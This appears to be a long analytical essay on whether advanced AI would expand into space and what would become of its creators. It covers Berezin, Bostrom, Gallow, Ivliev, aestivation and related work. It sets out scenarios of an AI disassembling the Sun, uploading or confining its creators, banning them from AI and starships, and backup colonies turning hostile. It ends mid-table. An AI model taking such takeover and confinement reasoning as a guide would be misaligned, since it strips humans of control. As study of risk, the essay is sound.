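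Because of timing, an AI would give up more by sparing the home system than the average suggests. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI that wanted material for computers would find nothing comparable until it reached another star, so it would want its creators' home first. Even if it took the Sun apart, it could still look after them by replacing Earth's sunlight, which would require fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second. A billion years' supply would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass, though the AI would also have to keep Earth from drifting away.

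Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might not preserve Earth. It could boil the oceans and keep its creators in a shelter, or use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as software. The second option would also remove most of the difficulty of taking them into space, because people stored as data need no air or food, and a small probe might carry millions. An AI that cared just enough to save its creators in this form could let them spread with it using very few extra resources, if it was willing to have them as neighbours.

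People might try to pay for their planet, but they would need something to sell. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of horses, whose numbers soon fell sharply after cars arrived. People might also fight. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would let an industrial boom kill them without resisting, because they would have to lose all their power almost at once. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks outcomes in between are unlikely. If he is right, creators who keep their planet will probably have kept most of their people too.

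Any surviving creators would still be a security risk, since they could build a rival AI. The ruling AI would probably guard them, which would be much easier than guarding a distant colony because its best machines and most of its attention could be a few light-seconds away. It might then permanently ban them from having advanced AI or starships.

### Being crowded out

Advanced AI could keep its creators from expanding into space without forbidding it. In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) argues that the first form of life to reach interstellar travel wipes out all competition as it grows, and that humanity still exists because it happens to be first. That life need not intend the destruction, just as a construction crew destroys an anthill because nobody has a reason to protect it. Even a considerate species may send out probes that are less careful. Berezin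 adds that a single rogue AI could fill a whole supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

Berezin writes about civilizations on other planets, and the idea that the same could happen to an expander's own makers is only an inference. The anthill comparison fits the makers badly, since an AI would almost certainly notice the people who built it. But the AI could still occupy everywhere they might have settled.

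In a second paper, *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019), Berezin tries to prove that a small lead always grows into total control. The party with the most resources can reach the most new ones, so a competitor that starts with 99 per cent of the leader's wealth has 0.99ᵗ times as much after t rounds, which is under 1 per cent after 500 rounds. This holds only if the richer party grows by a larger percentage each round. If both grew at the same rate, the competitor would stay at 99 per cent.

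An AI could probably leave for space before its creators, since machines are easier to send than people. If it left a century earlier and travelled at the same speed, it would reach every star a century before they did. Its creators could then settle only where it had left them room.

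## Whether a machine would have a motive to expand

An AI could expand into space before its creators only if it had some reason to go. Living things spread because the ones that spread left more descendants, and that history, which machines do not share, may account for some of people's urge to explore.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that intelligent machines may have no drive to expand, which would help explain why we see no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). They suspect that biological intelligence is usually a brief phase. Organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits that computers escape, so machines might overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years. Rees and Livio think such long-lived machines would hardly deepen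 the paradox, because natural selection would play no part in their development. Electronic successors "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might spend a billion years in quiet thought. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury had earlier called for a similar reassessment of the paradox, partly because of advances in computer science.

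Machine successors almost certainly need not expand. But this would explain the silence only if nearly all of them stayed put, and Rees and Livio give little reason to expect that. They also say that humans will be unable to fathom the machines' motives, so the idea that machines would choose a contemplative life is as much of a guess as any other. They advise astronomers to look for alien artefacts inside the Solar System, which could be here only if somebody had sent them between the stars.

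Evolution doesn't explain very well why a biological species would settle other stars either. Human ancestors benefited from moving into the next valley, where they could breathe and usually find food, but not from wanting to live in space. If people do settle space, it will probably be because they decided it would help them get other things they want, such as safety or knowledge. A machine could reason the same way. Expansion would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent has because it helps to achieve something else, rather than a final goal, which it has for its own sake.

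An AI's makers could also give it a motive to expand. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations based on the Drake equation in which AI came to dominate the Milky Way in most cases. The paper's optimistic scenario begins with a biological species sending out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them fit to live on. That AI expands because its makers assigned it the task, and its work would make it easier for them to follow.

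### Selection among copies

A machine with no wish to spread might still have descendants that do. Natural selection can occur without cells, as long as copies differ, later copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how often copying succeeds. Myths change this way as people retell them. Software does too, because developers vary an AI, keep the versions they like and drop the rest, even though the AI doesn't copy itself.

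An AI that spread through space could try to avoid evolving by making every copy identical. But a probe that builds from local ore and runs on local sunlight has to adjust to both, and news of each adjustment takes years to reach the other probes. As the copies become more different, any that get better at copying themselves will become more common. If so, the only sure way for an AI to avoid evolving is not to spread. Even if it stayed home, its creators might send out machines too simple to decide against copying themselves.

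Small advantages add up quickly on this timescale. Suppose that one probe in a million inherits a change that lets it leave 1 per cent more working copies per generation than the others, and that all of them compete for the same sites. After n generations, the ratio of changed probes to unchanged ones is

10⁻⁶ × 1.01ⁿ,

which reaches 1 after about 1,400 generations. If a probe needs 2,000 years to fly 20 light-years at 1 per cent of light speed and another 500 to build a copy, the changed probes would make up half the total in about 3.5 million years.

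The argument assumes that probes would pass changed goals on to their copies, and this is its weak point. A probe could adjust its furnace to local ore without its copies inheriting the adjustment, and checksums can protect the goals in its memory against nearly every copying error. If goals never vary, selection cannot change them. The argument therefore shows that a fleet with poor safeguards would probably come to consist mostly of probes that readily copy themselves, but not that every fleet would.

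The selection argument also doesn't apply to an AI that never copies itself. A single machine that repairs and upgrades itself for a billion years is not a population, so nothing favours a wish to spread over any other change. Its goals might drift towards expansion by accident, but they might also drift away from it. Selection can explain why most machines in a settled Galaxy would be good at spreading, but not why the first one left home. Selection could still shape what the Galaxy looks like, because if 999 AIs stayed at home and one spread, its copies would soon outnumber the rest.

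### An AI that advises against it

A wish to expand could also come from the creators, and an AI might talk them out of it. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov made this argument in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. By Ivliev's account, Popov expects civilisations to grow too complex for people to steer, and therefore to hand more and more of their largest decisions to AI. If they want to reach the stars mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would see little point in a galactic empire. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* adds conquest to the motives that Popov's AI would reject.

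Ivliev traces part of the idea to Rudolf Albrecht, who warned in 1988 that people might become passengers in the conquest of space, carried by systems they had built but no longer understood. Albrecht also thought the technology needed for expansion could change people's reasons for wanting to expand.

Popov's account doesn't depend on a takeover or a ban, so it is more believable than most of the reasons an AI might have for confining its creators. Something similar has happened without AI. Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove much of the Apollo programme, and the United States stopped landing people on the Moon in 1972, a few years after winning the race.

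Wanting to stand on another world is not an error in reasoning. A rational AI that served people who wanted adventure would look for a cheap and safe way to give it to them. If it refused because it thought adventure was silly, it would be acting on a preference of its own. Popov's argument therefore works only if the AI's goals leave out prestige and romance, or if its creators have deeper goals that staying home would serve better. Even then, it applies only to expansion that has no purpose beyond prestige and romance.

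### The case for backups

Ivliev agrees with Popov that an AI may have no interest in flags, heroic crews or empires, but argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that several ordinary goals favour sending something into space. A civilisation might want to survive a disaster at home, preserve its knowledge, or study living planets up close. It might also want to store genomes and embryos, keep spare computers near other stars, or keep open options whose value it cannot yet judge. Ivliev finds an early version of this outlook in the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who regarded spreading life and intelligence through space as a duty because he valued life itself.

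Some of these goals require much less than expansion. A probe can study a planet and then stop working, which is only exploration. Knowledge would be safe from most disasters in a vault on one of the home system's outer moons. The strongest of the six motives is survival, and Ivliev expresses it as an inequality. A backup programme is rational if

pV > c.

Here p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy or reset a civilisation with no backup outside its home system. V is how much the civilisation values surviving and preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the share of its total energy that the programme uses. V has to be on the same scale as c to compare the two sides, so suppose V = 1 means that survival is worth as much as everything the civilisation could do with its energy over those billion years.

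Ivliev imagines 10,000 small probes, each of 10 kilograms and travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, which would need 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules in total. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts has about 3.2 × 10³² joules available over a billion years, so c, the fraction the probes would use, is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the probes have to be 500-tonne replicators like the one Freitas designed, c rises to about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. With p at 1 per cent and V at 1, pV is 0.01, which is more than 100 million times the higher value of c. Even if braking fuel, manufacturing and failed launches raised the energy needed a thousandfold, pV would still be far larger than c.

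Ivliev concludes that a risk-averse agent needs only a nonzero p and a finite V, but the inequality is slightly stricter, because p must exceed c/V. The difference hardly matters for a patient AI that cares about survival, since even the heavy probes would be worth sending at a p of one in ten billion. It does matter for an impatient AI, such as one that values each year 1 per cent less than the year before. Suppose this AI considers sending one backup to Proxima Centauri, a trip of 420 years. If the 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over the billion years, the AI gains about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it values. Launching a 10-kilogram probe uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² on the same scale, so the AI would still send it. It would not send a 500-tonne probe, which would use nearly 5,000 times as much as the AI would gain.

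The value of p should also include only disasters that a refuge elsewhere in the home system would not survive. Ivliev's examples include asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and the collapse of local resources. A self-sufficient shelter near Neptune could get a civilisation through most of those. The ageing Sun would eventually affect the whole system, but with so much warning that an AI could put off leaving for hundreds of millions of years. The remaining risks are sudden disasters that strike everywhere at once, such as a war across the system or a failure of the AI itself. An AI that trusted itself might therefore put p far below 1 per cent, though it would have to be extraordinarily confident to put p below c.

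Another objection is that an advanced civilisation might use its energy for computing at home instead of expanding. Ivliev replies that it could do both, using nearly all its energy for computing and sparing a trillionth for backups. This is a good reply as long as backups do no harm when nothing goes wrong.

### When the backup is the danger

A backup could also turn on the civilisation that sent it. Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication is a serious risk and proposes strict limits on it, but the inequality has no term for danger. Let e be the chance that a backup works when the home civilisation needs it, q the chance over the same billion years that it becomes a threat, and D the loss if it does. The condition becomes

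epV > c + qD.

If a hostile backup would destroy everything the civilisation values, then D = V. With c as small as Ivliev estimates, it almost drops out, and the condition reduces to

ep > q.

Whether a backup is worth building depends on whether it is more likely to save the civilisation than to destroy it. The low cost of probes, on which Ivliev's case rests, barely affects the answer. If the chance of a disaster that would require the backup (p) is 1 per cent, and the backup has an even chance of working, then the chance that the backup itself destroys the civilisation (q) must be below 0.5 per cent.

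The risk grows with the number of backups. If each of 10,000 backups independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning on its makers, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 per cent. The disaster they insure against has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the programme would be more than nine times as likely to ruin the civilisation as to save it.

A smaller programme might still be worthwhile. If backups fail independently, the nth one helps only if a disaster strikes and all the earlier ones have failed. It is worth sending as long as

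pe(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ > q₁,

where q₁ is the chance that a single backup becomes a threat. The table keeps p at 1 per cent and e at 50 per cent.

| Chance that one backup destroys its makers | Number of backups worth sending |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 16 |

The number of backups worth sending grows slowly because each extra one halves the chance that none will work but adds as much danger as the last. Even if backups were very reliable, only a handful would be justified, compared with the million to a billion sites that Ivliev's programme could eventually produce. The table's numbers are too low if a hostile backup could do only limited harm. For instance, if an attack would destroy only a hundredth of what the civilisation values, the AI could send the same number even if each backup were 100 times as likely to turn hostile.

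The danger also depends on what the backup can do. A block of stored data with no engine, factory or mind is almost harmless, but it saves nobody unless someone finds it and can read it. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, and p is also 1 per cent, the archive is worth sending as long as its chance of causing ruin is below 1 in 10,000, which seems easy to achieve. A thriving colony might have a 90 per cent chance of carrying the civilisation on, but it is not worth sending if it also has a 2 per cent chance of destroying its home world. These percentages are invented, and the comparison would come out differently if colonies were safer.

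Universe Today describes Ivliev's probes as holding enough knowledge, and perhaps enough biological material, for an advanced AI to rebuild the civilisation from scratch. Such a probe would need the means to build factories and an AI capable of running them, and a probe that rebelled would need the same things. A designer can make a backup safer by removing abilities, but this also makes it less useful in the disaster it is meant for.

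Ivliev's proposed remote shutdown has the same drawback. It would reduce q, at least for nearby backups, but if the disaster at home is a failure of the ruling AI itself, that AI could order all its backups to shut down. To guard against its own failure, an AI would have to send at least one backup that it could not switch off.

An AI's confidence in itself may matter less than it seems. Suppose the only serious danger at home is that the ruling AI fails and ruins everything, with probability f. It sends one backup run by a copy of itself, which also fails with probability f, and a share h of the copy's failures end with it destroying the home civilisation. Leaving out the launch cost, the AI should send the backup when

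ef > hf, or e > h.

An AI's reliability cancels out of the decision to send a backup, because an AI that thinks failure very unlikely sees less need for a backup but also less danger in one. If a backup has an even chance of working, the AI should send one unless more than half of the copy's failures would lead to catastrophe at home. Many failures would only leave the copy broken. This result depends on the two AIs failing independently. If both had the same hidden flaw, the copy would be useless when the original failed, so the backup would be much less likely to work.

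A copy might also fail more often than the original when it is far from home. If it were ten times as likely to fail, the condition would be e > 10h, and an AI would send the copy only if fewer than about one in 20 failures would lead to catastrophe at home. A ruler that expects its distant copies to be that unreliable could still refuse to expand.

### Small probes, with or without settlers

Together, Popov's argument and Ivliev's reply are compatible with small-scale expansion. An AI that does not care about glory has no reason to build a galactic empire, but it has a fairly good reason to send out a few archives and small probes if it values anything that a disaster at home could destroy. It would need a stronger reason to let them multiply. An AI whose goal concerned only events on its home planet would have no reason to send even an archive, since a copy around another star would not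 benefit that planet.

Ivliev calls the result quiet expansion, in which small, low-power machines spread in ways that would be hard to see from other stars. The machines would hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and show restraint in transforming planets. They would choose systems for their scientific value, for resources or to protect living worlds. Ivliev expects an AI to prefer these methods because they waste less energy, disturb living planets less and carry less risk. A site that mined an asteroid to repair itself would count as expansion even if no living person had gone there, but an archive that only drifted past a star would not.

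Machines might carry their creators into space as cargo. Ivliev suggests that they could transport genomes, embryos, microbes and instructions for restoring ecosystems, with no need to remake a planet on arrival. The machines' instructions would determine whether any of the embryos grew up. An AI that wanted settlers could raise them as soon as it had built somewhere for them to live, while one that wanted only a backup for the home civilisation might leave them frozen for as long as that civilisation survived.

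## How much an AI's goals would require

An AI that only wanted insurance could stop at a handful of small probes. If an AI went to other stars for their matter and energy, how much it took would depend on how much its final goal could use. Some goals can use everything within reach. Others are satiable, meaning that limited resources can achieve them fully or almost fully.

### Why almost any goal might call for more

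Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal, so intelligent agents of many kinds will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The goals he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue these goals without feeling any urge to, as people do when they file tax returns.

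Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might have no goal except to calculate digits of pi, so nobody can assume that it would stop seeking material resources as it became wiser. It would still need computers, and with more matter and energy it could build more of them.

A superintelligence without serious rivals would probably develop self-replicating probes. Bostrom argues that it could then gradually colonise much of the observable universe with only one successful launch, so even resources of marginal value would be worth collecting. He expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow outwards from the home planet until the expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach.

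Bostrom's prediction has important qualifications. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent whose probes take many resources to build, and an agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands what a superintelligence should do if it suspects that others exist. He adds in a footnote that a ruler unsure of its own stability might refuse to develop technology that could help rebels. Self-replicating probes are an obvious candidate, and this concern is close to the control argument's premise that one disloyal colony could ruin everything.

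### From useful to worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to acquire them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some items on Bostrom's list but argues that the second doesn't follow from it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes years and usually fails. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

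Defenders of the thesis can answer that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about the AI's desires. For instance, an AI might strongly dislike having copies of itself that it could not watch. This reply is weaker for an AI whose goal depends on energy, because a probe uses so little.

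Gallow then tests the thesis with a model in which nobody knows what the AI wants. Its desires give each possible outcome a random value. Every outcome has the same average value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the value of one outcome is independent of the value of another. In a one-off choice between two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either, so if the options are to stay home or expand, the chance of expansion is 50 per cent. If there are three options, such as staying, sending one archive and settling the Galaxy, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being preferred.

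Much of this follows from how the model draws goals. An outcome includes the AI's own action, so a random goal may value sitting still as highly as anything the AI could achieve by moving. Since the values of outcomes are also independent, resources are not useful for goals in general. Gallow accepts that engineers who train a machine to do a task are unlikely to give it desires like these. But the model reflects the premise that we can infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence, and on that premise a confident prediction of expansion looks unsupported.

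Gallow finds that random goals are biased towards keeping one's desires, towards options that leave less to chance, and towards options that allow more choices later. As an example of the last bias, an AI might see a different prize each day for 100 days and be able to take only one. If its liking for each prize is drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize has a 1 per cent chance of being its favourite, so the AI lets that prize go 99 times out of 100.

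A galaxy's resources would presumably give an AI more choices than one planetary system, so a bias towards having more choices favours expansion. But the same bias could favour waiting, because an AI that stays home this century can still leave in the next, while one that has launched self-replicating probes may be unable to recall them. A bias against leaving things to chance also favours staying home, since a million colonies are harder to predict than one system. In Gallow's model, however, this second bias makes no difference to a one-off choice between only two options.

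Sebastian (2026) challenges the thesis on different grounds in *Against Grabby Expansion*, a self-published paper written in dialogue with the language model Claude. Sebastian traces the idea of an expanding superintelligence back through mid-century automata theory to H. G. Wells's Martians and calls it a projection of industrial capitalism. Buddhist thinkers, by contrast, imagined an advanced mind as one released from craving. This history is a good reason to check the assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is false. Sebastian also argues that the burden of expansion rises so steeply that expanding lineages die out. In the paper's simulation, lineages that stay in balance with their surroundings last 4.5 times as long, but the simulation assumes this steep rise, so the result illustrates the claim without testing it.

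### How much risk the gain would justify

Gallow's complaint that costs and risks are missing can be met by putting them in. Suppose an AI either stays at home, where its goal reaches a value V_h, or expands and reaches a higher value V_e. Expansion has a chance q of ruining everything, home included, which leaves a value of zero. For now, staying carries no risk. An AI that maximises expected value expands when

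(1 − q)V_e > V_h, or q < 1 − V_h/V_e.

If expansion multiplies the AI's resources by 10¹¹, roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy, and value is proportional to resources, then V_h/V_e is 10⁻¹¹ and the AI expands unless ruin is almost certain. If the home system already provides 99.9 per cent of the attainable value, the AI refuses to expand when q exceeds 0.1 per cent. Other goals fall between these two cases.

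| How value depends on resources | Share of the value available at home | Highest risk of ruin the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 part in 10¹¹ | 99.999999999% |
| As the square root | 3 parts in a million | 99.9997% |
| As the tenth root | 8% | 92% |
| As the logarithm of power in watts | 71% | 29% |
| Satiable, nearly satisfied at home | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The logarithmic row starts from the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and adds the same value for every tenfold increase. The risk the AI would accept depends on the starting point. If the first 10¹⁶ watts were worth nothing, it would accept a risk of up to 51 per cent.

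An AI with a proportional goal would take a very risky gamble if it had to, but it would much prefer to reduce the risk first. Light leaving today can eventually cover 16.6 billion light-years, by Olson's figure, and that distance shrinks by about one light-year a year. A million-year delay would therefore lose only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable volume. If home were safe in the meantime and the AI did not discount the future, it would accept that delay to cut the risk of ruin from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. So the most expansionist goal in the table could cause a very long pause, though not a permanent one.

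Staying home is not really free of risk. Let r be the chance of ruin if the AI stays, and let q now cover ruin from every source if it goes, including any home disaster that its colonies could not make good. The condition becomes

q < 1 − (1 − r)V_h/V_e.

For the satiable AI, a home risk r of 1 per cent raises the limit on q from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. If colonies would rescue its goal from half of the disasters at home, the other half use up 0.5 percentage points of that limit, leaving about 0.6 points for new dangers that the colonies create. Only a sixth of this allowance comes from the extra resources, and the rest comes from insurance, the subject of Ivliev's inequality. Home risk changes almost nothing for the proportional AI, which was willing to leave anyway.

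### Why a satisfied AI might still leave

An AI may never entirely finish even a small goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before. But as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else the AI valued, it would continue, and it might gather more resources to do so.

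An AI that keeps checking its work to reduce doubt has less reason to expand to other stars than it may seem. If each independent check misses an error one time in ten, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 10 billion after ten checks and one in 10²⁰ after 20. A single planetary system has room for an enormous number of checks, so the remaining doubt soon comes from mistakes that all the checks share, which more of the same machines would not find. A second star helps mainly against dangers specific to the home system.

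The risk of ruin is also a downside for the AI, and Bostrom's example requires that expansion have no downside. If the AI's chance of having failed is only one in a billion, expanding can raise its chance of success by at most that much, so it should refuse if expansion has even a one in 100 million chance of wrecking everything. A rebel colony could defeat the goal of keeping 32 paperclips in existence by destroying them, but if the goal is only to have made them, rebellion poses no risk to it because nothing that happens later can undo the AI's success.

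Bostrom extends the argument to an AI that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. Such an AI could turn distant matter into computers that work out better uses for the planet's resources, or into defences around the planet, though it would have no use for a backup at another star. The benefit again depends on how much is left to gain. Answers from a computer 100 light-years away would arrive at least 200 years after the AI asked, and many would no longer be needed.

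Rivals are a more serious reason to expand. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) warn that being content to stay home is risky because expansive civilisations may exist. An AI that held one star system could be surrounded by a civilisation that held millions. As that civilisation's call for reinforcements spread outwards, the forces arriving would grow with the square of time, while the AI would have only what was already at home. The AI would still have a defender's usual advantages, such as short supply lines, and Sandberg and colleagues leave open which side would win.

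An AI can avoid this position by taking territory first, and it doesn't have to use what it takes. A few machines in each star system would be enough if they could repair themselves with local rock and stop newcomers from building. This would still be expansion, even if one planet could meet the AI's own needs. An early start would help. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that even a billion-year lead would allow a civilisation to dominate its local supercluster of galaxies.

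Guard posts could become rivals and, like backups, are more dangerous the more of them there are. They are worth having only if they reduce the danger from strangers by more than they add, and there is no evidence that any strangers exist. An AI has more reason to expect rivals built by its creators. It could prevent those more simply by keeping its creators at home than by setting up guard posts, so a satiable AI that believed it was alone in the universe might act pre-emptively only against its creators.

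### What favours staying

Discounting the future is one reason to stay. An AI that values each year 1 per cent less than the one before would treat a Sun-like star's endless output as equal to about 100 years of it, or 1.2 × 10³⁶ joules. Launching Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of light speed takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. If value is proportional to energy and the energy counts wherever the AI uses it, the launch is worthwhile as long as

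0.99ᵗ × 1.2 × 10³⁶ > 4.5 × 10¹³,

where t is the travel time in years. The limit is about 5,100 years, enough to cross 51 light-years. An AI that cared that little about the future could still cross the Galaxy in short hops, since the probe at each new star would face the same choice again. At 10 per cent a year the limit drops below 5 light-years, which from the Sun takes in only the Alpha Centauri system.

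Discounting also wouldn't lead an AI to stop expanding once it had started. Bostrom points out that, from today's perspective, discounting shrinks the value of the resources used in a launch 100 million years from now by the same factor as the launch's reward. Discounting therefore keeps an AI at home only if the AI discounts steeply over the time needed to reach the next star.

Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to be patient. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it, and a mature civilisation would have removed most of the dangers. A digital mind could also switch itself off for the journey and experience no wait. Selection may also mean that the civilisations that expand tend to be patient, since impatient ones never finish projects that take a million years. This doesn't show that advanced civilisations in general are patient, because the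 impatient ones may have stayed where they were.

Some goals give an AI less reason to settle distant places. If an AI cares about knowledge that its whole civilisation shares, a colony that can never send a message home adds nothing. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that such an AI would gain little by expanding beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity can hold together. That limit still permits the settlement of the entire Milky Way, so it is a weak case for staying home. A goal about events on one planet restrains an AI much more, although the AI might still build the computers and defences that Bostrom describes.

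### Diminishing returns and cooperation

In the table, diminishing returns are a matter of arithmetic. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) argues that they are the normal case and make societies and AIs more cooperative. When extra resources bring little benefit, giving some away does the giver little harm, and a partner may return the favour in bad times. For example, a hunter shares a big catch and later survives a run of bad luck because another hunter shares too. On this argument, old societies and AIs would be considerate as well as rich. They would want a good reason before doing anything as drastic as taking over a galaxy, and because of diminishing returns they would seldom have one.

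Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they eventually grow more slowly than every root of the resources, including the tenth root and the hundredth. Logarithmic growth meets this strict definition, but square-root growth is too fast. The distinction is useful because, as the table shows, an AI whose value grew as the square root of its resources would expand at almost any risk.

Studies that Vallstrom cites find that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income and that research becomes less productive as it goes on. Adding computing power can also bring diminishing returns on hard problems. If each extra variable doubles the work, a galaxy with 10¹¹ times the computing power of the home system can handle only 36 more variables in the same time.

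Vallstrom argues that wealth encourages cooperation, citing falling homicide rates, growing tolerance and an experiment in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in several studies where one player offered another a share of a sum of money, the share fell as the sum grew.

Diminishing returns and cooperation are not enough to show that AIs will leave galaxies alone. Logarithmic returns never reach zero, so an AI that had them would still expand if the risk and the resources required were small enough. Income adds less and less to a person's happiness partly because one person can use only so much. An AI that wanted as many happy people as possible, or as many digits of pi, would have no such limit. Cooperation gives an AI a reason to leave alone whatever someone else needs, but most star systems may contain nobody to cooperate with.

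Vallstrom's argument works best for AIs that resemble comfortable people and think that large-scale engineering does some harm. But a cooperative AI with modest needs would have little reason to deny its creators the stars it didn't want, and might help them leave if they asked.

### Turning inward

An AI's goals could require a lot of computing without requiring much space. The futurist John Smart has suggested that advanced civilisations build ever smaller, faster and denser computers and lose interest in outer space.

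Density is an advantage because a signal crosses a small machine sooner than a large one. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would need 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster. That delay hardly matters to a civilisation of separate happy minds, each of which can run on its own, but it matters a lot to a single line of thought in which every step depends on the one before. A mind spread between the Sun and Proxima Centauri would wait more than eight years for each exchange between its halves, so an AI that wanted to be one fast mind would gain little from a second star.

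An inward-looking AI would still need fuel and somewhere to put its waste heat. If it could convert all of the Sun's mass to energy, that would supply 10¹⁶ watts for about 6 × 10²³ years, so a modest AI of this kind would need no distant matter for a very long time. An AI that used more power would run short sooner, and distant fuel would then be worth fetching even though distant computers were not. The best place for cooling may also be elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues note that the edges of the largest black holes are now far colder than empty space, and the nearest very large one is at the centre of the Galaxy, some 26,000 light-years away. An AI that moved there need not keep its old system or settle any others.

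Turning inward explains an AI's own behaviour better than it explains its creators' behaviour. An AI absorbed in its own thoughts might let its creators go wherever they liked, unless it feared they would come back with a rival or wanted the home system's fuel for itself.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations might gather resources and then wait before using them. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. The idea depends on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

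E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A well-designed computer can avoid most erasures by running its calculations reversibly, but it still has to correct errors, and correcting them erases bits.

The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule spent today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, used late enough, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if used now. An AI with a goal that can be fully satisfied could therefore get a vast amount of computing without expanding into space, if it waited.

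An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would still have reason to expand before waiting, because it could compute more with a billion star systems than with one. The proposal has civilisations expand first and sleep afterwards. They could not put off expanding, because the Milky Way's small group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest in about 100 billion years, long before the universe reaches its lowest temperature. They could leave the stars burning in the meantime, because an average star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, a small loss to anyone able to turn the rest into energy.

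The sleeper would also have to protect the resources it was saving. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving machines on watch to stop invaders, young civilisations and impatient members of the sleeper's own society from wasting them. They give the example of a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. Under this plan the AI would have machines in every star system, while its creators might have to stay at home or sleep until it was time to use the resources.

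Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer to something else. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder must go into the background radiation, where the energy needed depends on how cold the radiation is. But the universe is full of things that can still take in disorder, such as pairs of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures, and the cold one can absorb the disorder, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the objects were to begin with, not on the temperature of space.

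Waiting begins to pay only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to a single temperature. What remains then is the difference between that matter and the colder sky. Bennett and colleagues show that matter at temperature T_R, with heat capacity C, can power

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures when the sky is at temperature T. With the matter at 300 degrees above absolute zero and the sky at 3, the second bracket comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.03, it comes to about 9,990, a gain of more than a hundredfold. A civilisation that used up the difference straight away would get only the smaller amount.

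Even this last gain is a reason to collect more matter before waiting. With a little inert material, a civilisation could build a large insulated box, trap some of the background radiation in it and put its disorder there. It could then recover the benefit later, which it couldn't do if it released the disorder into open space. Cold matter that would otherwise be useless therefore has value, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilisation more reason to control as much as possible. They caution that their model simplifies the expanding universe and may not hold in the very far future.

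Their objection undermines the reason for waiting but not the reason for expanding. Whether or not the objection holds, an AI that wants all the computation it can get should secure distant matter early, and its creators would be in its way. Any energy they used around another star, now or later, would be energy the AI could have used itself.

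## How the AI's design changes the outcome

An AI that took distant matter for itself would leave less for its creators, but an AI with no interest in that matter would not necessarily keep them at home. What happens to them depends on whether the AI governs, meaning that it could stop anyone else from leaving, and whether it permits others to expand. The table assumes an AI that does not itself want to expand.

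| Does the AI govern? | Does it permit others to expand? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The creators decide |
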